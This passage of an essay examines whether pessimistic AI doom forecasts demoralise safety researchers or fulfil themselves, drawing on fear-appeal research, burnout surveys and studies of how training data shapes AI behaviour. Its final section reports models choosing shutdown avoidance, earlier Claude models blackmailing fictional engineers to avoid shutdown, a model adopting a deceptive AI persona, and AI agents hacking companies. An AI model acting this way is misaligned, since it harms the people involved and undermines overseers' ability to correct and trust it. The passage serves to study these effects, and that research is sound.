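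Other readers became more motivated. One said that the post, along with a report on an alignment strategy they considered unworkable, had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". They now saw that the experts had no solution. Another was reorganising their life for the same reason, and a third had decided not to leave the problem to experts.

These were statements of intention, and some were modest. The reader who wanted to solve alignment planned to think about it for four days. They lived in Europe, knew of no organisations there doing such work, and expected alignment to remain a hobby.

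The thread doesn't show which effect was larger. People who lost interest had little reason to comment, and people who felt inspired may not have followed through. The number of people on each side also matters less than what they would have done otherwise. If the post made 20 established researchers 10% less productive, the field would lose two researchers' worth of work each year, and a few new hobbyists would not replace it.

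### Different frames for different people

One of Yudkowsky's colleagues said they loved both the post and the hostile comment. They thought the commenter's defiance could make people lose sight of reality, and trying to die with dignity could make them lose motivation. Since people's minds differ, the colleague advised everyone to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked, rather than recommending Yudkowsky's framing to everyone who does good work on the problem.

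A commenter under Ladish's essay thought people might need different attitudes at different times. The commenter had gone through a period of mourning and acceptance in October 2017 and considered it important, but did not think mourning was the right mood for daily work. They thought the talk of death made people face the forecast, and so less tempted to break moral rules or quietly rely on optimistic assumptions. Once people had understood this, the commenter thought, many would probably work better by thinking about outs.

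Others worried that a more cheerful slogan would bring the self-deception back. One reader sensed "subtle denial" in Ladish's wording. Another suspected that people liked the slogan because it was less depressing, and doubted that it directed their work usefully. Someone else argued that people should use the time while AGI still seems distant to get used to the prospect of dying, so that they don't first panic when a miracle gives them something to do.

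That argument assumes that facing a fear makes people less afraid. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, described an exception on the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He has a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. The friend constantly checks the weather and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe if he checks the weather constantly. Greenberg thinks that people who keep reading alarming news about AI can maintain their anxiety similarly. If so, one period of mourning might make a person more resilient, but rereading grim forecasts every day would not.

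Readers also tried to find a better name. One suggested "die with honor", and another proposed DISCO, for dying with integrity, sanity, courage and optimization. Someone replied that any slogan starting with "dying with" sounds as though people have given up.

Ruby Bloom published *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* within two weeks of Yudkowsky's post. In April 2025, Bloom followed it with a collection of other people's approaches and *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*. *A Slow Guide* separates four questions that Yudkowsky had addressed with the single word "dignity": what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel. A person can then share Yudkowsky's pessimism and still decide to feel hopeful or to think about other things.

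The longer guide quotes a letter from Bloom's wife to their infant daughter. She wrote that she did not know whether they could give the child a world that would last, but they could give her "a house filled with love". They can do this even if the world ends, just as people can still earn a bit of dignity, but it does not improve humanity's log-odds of survival.

The guide *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, last updated in 2023, sorts such writing by whether it focuses on wellbeing or determination. It suggests that some people need time to grieve, while others need to turn their terror into motivation.

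### Experiments with gloomy messages

Researchers have studied for decades whether frightening people makes them act. In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed that this depends on whether people think they can do anything about the danger. If they do, they try to reduce the danger, and if they don't, they try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject.

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of frightening messages, such as health warnings, covering 248 samples and about 27,000 people. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, and when they asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

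This counts against the claim that frightening people generally demoralises them. But health warnings usually concern dangers that people can avoid, and Yudkowsky told his readers that they almost certainly could not avoid this one. Adding bits gives them something to do, though it probably won't prevent what they fear. Safety work also takes years of repeated effort, and fear is less effective at producing repeated behaviour.

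A larger experiment measured effort directly. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message designed to cause negative emotions.

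Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share information about the climate on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But it seemed to reduce the number of trees people earned, and it lowered support for climate policies among people who initially had doubts about climate change. The researchers suggest that emphasising the consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile.

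The researchers also suggest that participants may simply have run out of time or patience, since the approaches that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete and the tree task came last. Like the gloomy message, inviting people to work together seemed to reduce planting, as did asking them to write a letter to a member of a future generation about their efforts to protect the planet. When the researchers adjusted for time, five approaches, not including the gloomy message, increased planting, and some still reduced it.

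Later experiments make the evidence less clear. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* tested many of the same messages, including one meant to cause negative emotions. People became more willing to make an effort when researchers presented climate change as an immediate, local threat or challenged their tendency to defend the existing social system, though neither message is especially cheerful. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, the best strategies asked people to think about future outcomes for themselves and those close to them. This slightly supports Ladish's habit of imagining the future he wants, although imagining a bad future might work too.

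These findings apply only loosely to AI safety researchers. The participants in the large experiment read one message and did a boring task for a few minutes, whereas researchers live with their forecast for years and have salaries, colleagues and problems they find interesting. Most researchers have already heard the bad news, and those who couldn't bear it may have left. The participants are more like people deciding whether to enter the field, such as the MIT student and the two friends. Even for them, a message about climate change is a poor substitute for a forecast that everyone will almost certainly die.

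The climate research is also a reason to distrust confident claims about what motivates people. In a related study, behavioural scientists and members of the public predicted how the 11 approaches would affect Americans. For tree planting, neither group's predictions were more accurate than guessing that nothing would work. Yudkowsky, Ladish and their commenters were making similar predictions about a much smaller and more unusual group.

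A climate activist from Scientist Rebellion, whose members deliberately risk jail, commented under the 2022 post that despair had paralysed so many people that it threatened the movement. Members now ask one another which actions give them energy and which they could keep up for another decade. The activist thought this had reduced burnout, and that people can find the kind of hope that makes them act without being optimistic. This is one member's account, but it is relevant because it describes people who have spent years on a problem they think they are losing.

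### Burnout among people who work on the danger

In 2026 Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar problems. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, and most were aged 25 to 45. The median respondent reported six psychological difficulties. The most common was trouble switching off from work, at 68%, and 59% reported some experience of burnout. Just over half said these difficulties had hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder.

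Hopelessness or depression was much less common, at 29%, though critics of Yudkowsky's stance would expect it to be widespread. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the results with studies of early-career academics that GPT had helped find.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder |
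| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% had symptoms of a depressive disorder |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of their mental health |

The questions differ, so small gaps between the columns mean little. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety blame the prospect of the end of the world for problems that come from long hours, insecure careers and competition for status. Another commenter replied that academia is notorious for poor mental health and that AI safety has more money. A third pointed out that many people in AI safety also move from one short fellowship or grant to the next.

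The survey did not single out people with a high p(doom), so it can't show whether pessimists are worse off than their colleagues. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) also notes that the respondents chose to take part and that many of them worked on other causes. It reports first-hand a fair amount of burnout in the summer of 2026 at Constellation, an office shared by people from many AI safety organisations. One resident was about to make a major life change to work in the field but burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. Workload alone did not seem to explain it. The people around the resident talked about AI at lunch, at home and at evening events.

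A senior programme manager suggested that people burn out even when they don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". Therapists told Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for the podcast, that people often feel excited when they first learn about these dangers and later live in a constant low-level state of emergency.

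If the main problem is that people can't stop working, Yudkowsky's stance could make it worse, because someone who counts bits of log-odds can always try to add one more. It could also help, because people can meet the goal of making a slightly better effort and go home satisfied, whereas they would fail every day if the goal were to save the world. Yudkowsky used the stance in this second way, writing that he had earned a lot of dignity already and could "afford to be a little kind to myself".

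Greenberg suggests that people experiment with other sources of motivation, starting with small tasks. He borrows a distinction from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, between "dirty fuel", such as guilt and self-criticism, and "clean fuel", such as curiosity or enjoyment of doing good. He says guilt often motivates people to work, but the motivation may not last and guilt does them a lot of psychological harm.

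Another forum commenter argued that people change careers and work hard because they believe the stakes are enormous and too few people are working on the problem, and that the same belief makes them anxious. Removing the stress entirely might therefore also remove their reason for joining the field.

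## The criticism that the stance brings about the outcome it predicts

If pessimism drives enough people away from safety work, it could help to cause the catastrophe it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the view that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

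### When giving up makes the forecast true

Suppose humanity's chance of survival starts at −8 bits, or 0.4%, and a full effort by everyone who could help would add 9 bits. If people in the field are hopeful and make that effort, the log-odds rise to +1 bit, a 67% chance. If they believe the chance is 0.4% and give up, it stays at 0.4%. A hopeful forecast and a gloomy one would each be accurate if people in the field believed it.

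If the starting point is −10 bits, or a 0.1% chance of survival, and a full effort adds only 2 bits, then a hopeful field that works as hard as it can reaches 0.4%. The gloomy forecast is then accurate, and believing it lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The two starting chances both round to 0%, so people can hardly use them to tell which world they live in. The worlds differ in how much effort can achieve, and the dispute is about that difference. It matters even if gloom only makes people work a little less. Cutting effort by a tenth lowers the chance of survival from 67% to 52% in the first world, and from 0.39% to 0.34% in the second.

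Yudkowsky expected a handful of projects to add a few more bits, which puts him close to the second world. But in the opening summary of his 2022 post, he also predicted that humanity would not "even try very hard". A forecast can change how hard people try, though not how difficult alignment is, so this part of his prediction could be self-fulfilling in Merton's sense.

The model also supports a defence of Yudkowsky. A pessimistic forecast can bring about the outcome it predicts only if people stop working when the odds look bad, and he proposed counting bits so that they would keep working. If the field made a full effort at 0.4%, its chance of survival would reach 67% in the first world, whatever it believed. So the criticism applies to the forecast, and to the stance only if the stance fails to keep people working.

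### How gloom could do harm

The MIT student's group of three mostly decided against working on AI, which is an example of talented people staying away. Evidence on whether grim messages discourage people in general is mixed. Amodei complains that safety advocates have oddly failed to give people "something inspiring to fight for", and the same could be said of the 2022 post, which told readers not to set their hearts on survival.

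Developers could use the forecast as an excuse to ignore warnings. Yudkowsky imagined managers ignoring a warning about their AI system in this way, reasoning that if the gloomy prophecies are true "there's nothing anybody can do about it anyways".

This excuse depends on doom being inevitable, not just on the danger being large. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone if anybody builds it, but that people can decide not to, has a very strong reason to stop. Only someone who expects others to go ahead regardless can conclude that stopping saves nobody. The post also encouraged that conclusion, since Yudkowsky expected a rival to carry on if the leading companies backed off.

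In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that companies that truly believe their products might destroy humanity should stop at once and use all their resources to stop other laboratories, instead of posing as "reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology". Competition and profit would explain why companies carry on even if they were not fatalistic, so it is hard to say how much the forecast of catastrophe contributes.

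Officials may also respond badly to the stance. Amodei thinks some of the least sensible people dominated the debate about AI risk in 2023 and 2024, using language that reminded others of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He says this made a backlash inevitable, turned the subject into a cultural dispute and led to gridlock. In his account, officials stopped listening rather than becoming fatalistic, and by 2025 and 2026 many political decisions were driven more by AI's opportunities than by its risks.

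Amodei gives no evidence that the warnings caused this shift, and the money to be made from AI could have caused it without them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei is trying to look like a sensible middle ground while striking down "anyone who speaks too plainly". Amodei also has a stake in the argument, since he runs a company that builds AI systems.

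Finally, warning people that AI will be powerful enough to kill everyone also draws attention to its power. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". As Smoking Robot (2023) quotes him, Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few people took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

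Altman was not a neutral witness, as Yudkowsky had been criticising him in public. The events Altman listed also happened years before the 2022 post. They suggest that Yudkowsky's early writing drew attention to AGI, but not that the idea of near-certain doom attracted the founders.

A forum discussion, *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, contains similar claims about other writers. One is that *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI within a few years and urged the United States to build it first, "probably caused Project Stargate to some extent". Stargate, announced at the White House, is a plan to build enormous data centres for OpenAI. In the same discussion, Richard Ngo suggests that Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about ruinous competition influenced several leading AI companies, which then began to compete in that way. These claims are guesses, and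 most concern forecasts of powerful AI rather than of doom.

### When a warning defeats itself

A gloomy forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In the first world above, an announcement that humanity has a 0.4% chance of survival could frighten everyone into a full effort, which would raise the chance to 67%. If people then survived, the forecast would seem wrong even though it had prompted the effort that saved them.

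MIRI relied on this effect in its 2024 communications strategy, which aims to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. It predicted that ordinary political compromise would weaken safety laws until they were useless, and that policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative would kill everyone, including their children. Advisers had told MIRI to be more diplomatic and save up its credibility. MIRI replied that plenty of organisations were already doing that, and that only the "full unvarnished message" would lead to action on the scale it wanted.

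Political events in 2025 and 2026 do not clearly show whether such warnings work. Amodei's description of officials preoccupied with opportunity suggests that the warnings had achieved little by January 2026. Support for a slowdown grew later that year, after AI agents from OpenAI had hacked other companies. The hacking is the likelier cause, since the forecasts had already been public for years, but the earlier warnings may have helped people see why the hacking mattered.

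One critic of MIRI's strategy put the chance of extinction this century below 20% and thought AI would probably be very good for people alive today. On this view, a successful alarm could do great harm by preventing those benefits. If governments shut down AI development and everyone survived, nobody could easily tell whether the alarm had averted a catastrophe or been false.

People who agree on how listeners will react can also disagree about the alarm. Suppose a blunt warning has a 30% chance of leading to a slowdown that adds 2 bits and a 70% chance of causing a backlash that removes 1 bit.

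| Chance of survival before the warning | After a slowdown | After a backlash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 67% | 89% | 50% | 62% |

The warning is worth the risk for someone who starts with a 0.4% chance of survival, since a backlash can take away very little, but it is a mistake for someone who starts at 67%. MIRI is very pessimistic, while Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act decisively, so their different forecasts may explain part of their disagreement about speaking plainly.

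### Whether a forecaster should keep quiet

The simplest reply is that people should judge a forecast by whether it is true. MIRI says that it is "simply telling the truth as we know it". It adds that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with it in private and soften the message in public. It accepts that bluntness may lose it invitations in the short term, but expects to keep a reputation for honesty. A field that hid its forecasts to protect morale would lose that reputation.

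Truth is not quite enough to settle the matter if forecasts can fulfil themselves. Suppose people in the first world make a full effort if they hear that the chance of survival is at least 10%, and give up otherwise. A forecast of 20% produces a full effort and a 67% chance, so it was too low. A forecast of 5% makes everyone give up and leaves the chance at 0.4%, so it was too high. Only forecasts of 0.4% and 67% are accurate once people react to them, and accuracy is no reason to choose one over the other.

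A forecaster can avoid the problem by giving a 0.4% chance of survival if people give up and a 67% chance if they make a full effort. That forecast is true however people react to it, and it shows how much their effort matters. A single p(doom) doesn't show this, but Yudkowsky's scale partly does, because a project's value in bits measures how much the project improves the odds. Still, someone who hears only "0% to 0%" can't tell whether a full effort would add 2 bits or 9. MIRI's more recent message, that everyone dies *if* anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, is a conditional forecast of this kind.

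### When AI models read the forecasts

Forecasts of doom could also affect the machines they describe. Companies train language models on text from the internet, which includes science fiction about murderous robots, research on deceptive AI and essays like Yudkowsky's. A model learns to continue text plausibly. If most of its training text about advanced AI predicts betrayal, it might treat betrayal as the natural way for an advanced AI to behave.

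Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, raised this worry on 2 March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). The essay, as reproduced in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, calls for experiments and does not tell pessimists to stop speaking. Turner proposes that researchers first build a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale. If the results are positive, he wants a major company to apply the remedies to its own models.

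Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that Turner still considers the effect "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that much of the bad behaviour in today's models closely matches what people had predicted online. Those predictions may have been right, researchers may find only the behaviour they look for, or the predictions may have caused the behaviour.

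At least one case fits the last explanation. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research, probably because its training data included transcripts that Anthropic had published. The company had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

#### The pretraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four language models from scratch, changing only what each one read about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than commercial systems, and each read about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One model read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two read the unfiltered text plus computer-written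 documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one safe and one that would help an AI pursue its own ends, for example by avoiding shutdown. An AI model had written the scenarios from essays, interviews and textbook chapters about AI safety. The added documents covered the same situations as the scenarios from essays and interviews, but not those from textbooks, so the textbook scenarios tested whether the documents also affected the models' choices in situations they didn't cover.

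| What the model read | Unsafe choices, article scenarios | Unsafe choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the writing about AI made the models choose the unsafe action less often, which supports Turner's worry. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the drop does not measure the effect of gloomy forecasts alone. The extra bad examples increased unsafe choices by only six points on the scenarios they covered, and not at all on the others. They lowered the log-odds of choosing the safe action by about 0.35 bits, while the good examples raised them by about 3. These figures measure behaviour on a test and cannot be converted into log-odds of survival.

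Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained text predictor to act as a helpful assistant. After this stage, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the unsafe action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

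They also reported in a forum post on *Alignment Pretraining* that harmless further training weakens the effect of post-training. The models drift back towards how they behaved before post-training, so what they read early in training could affect their behaviour again.

The experiment's main limits are its small models and its two-option questions, which show what a model picks on a test but not what it would do with real tools. The researchers could afford only one training run of each kind. They also left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use to teach models to reason, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever leads to correct answers.

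#### Attempts to repeat it

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication. The researchers trained a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues, either all good or all bad, then gave it reasoning training but no safety training. On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the models came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller.

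In more realistic conversations, the model that had read about bad AI behaved about as well as the one that had read about good AI, and both did at least as well as a model that had read neither. When the models acted as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks that tempt them to cheat, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI had no good explanation for the cases in which the bad examples produced the better model, and noted that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Tomek Korbak, who led the work, said the result "cuts both ways" because good and bad expectations both wash out during later training.

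In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger and longer-lasting effect. It examined tests in which earlier Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. They treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and played the AI character they predicted for it. They misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

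They then trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. In their experiments, improvements of this kind persisted through reinforcement learning.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic publicly blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil". The evidence that good stories reduce blackmail is stronger than the evidence that such text caused it, since good stories could help even if the model had learned to blackmail from human characters. In its own post, Anthropic mainly suspects science fiction, which portrayed dangerous machines long before anyone published a p(doom) estimate.

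In September 2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters, that did not involve writing about AI doom. The researchers trained a model on documents about a fictional world in which AI clerks assign trading ships and follow a fair-minded charter even when it costs more. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the cheaper ship instead, although the model still endorsed the charter as often in conversation. If expectations of doom are equally fragile, ordinary training should remove them easily, but good expectations would be just as easy to remove.

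#### What the results mean for forecasters

Readers had already made this kind of criticism of the AI Futures Project, saying that its scenarios might cause the misalignment they described. The project's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, and that this difference will grow. The project calls any single scenario "a drop in the ocean".

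The numbers in the pretraining experiment support the second point. It took about 7 million documents, written around the test scenarios themselves, to raise unsafe choices by six points, so another essay about doom would change almost nothing. The filtered model's results suggest that the whole body of writing about AI could still matter.

The post also argues that AI companies can choose what their models read, even though nobody could get the whole world to stay silent. They could filter out stories of evil AI, label them so that a model learns to recognise them as bad examples, or add stories of good AI. The AI Futures Project remarked that if the worry were justified, a million stories about well-behaved AI would solve the problem. One of its contributors, Scott Alexander, later gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to produce about 5,000 novels in which AI goes well. Experiments by Tice and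 colleagues and by Anthropic suggest that the idea is more plausible than it sounded.

A science-fiction writer commenting on the Transformer article doubted that choosing what AI systems read would be enough. The writer thought AI systems misbehave in fiction for the same reason they would in reality, which is that avoiding shutdown and gaining power help with almost any goal. If so, AI systems would still have a motive to misbehave even if the stories were removed.

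The experiments also can't show how a system more capable than people would respond to what it has read. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that the problem may become far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because people have written much more negatively about those. A model that thinks of itself as a chatbot has millions of ordinary conversations to imitate, but one that thinks of itself as a superintelligence would have mostly fiction and forecasts.
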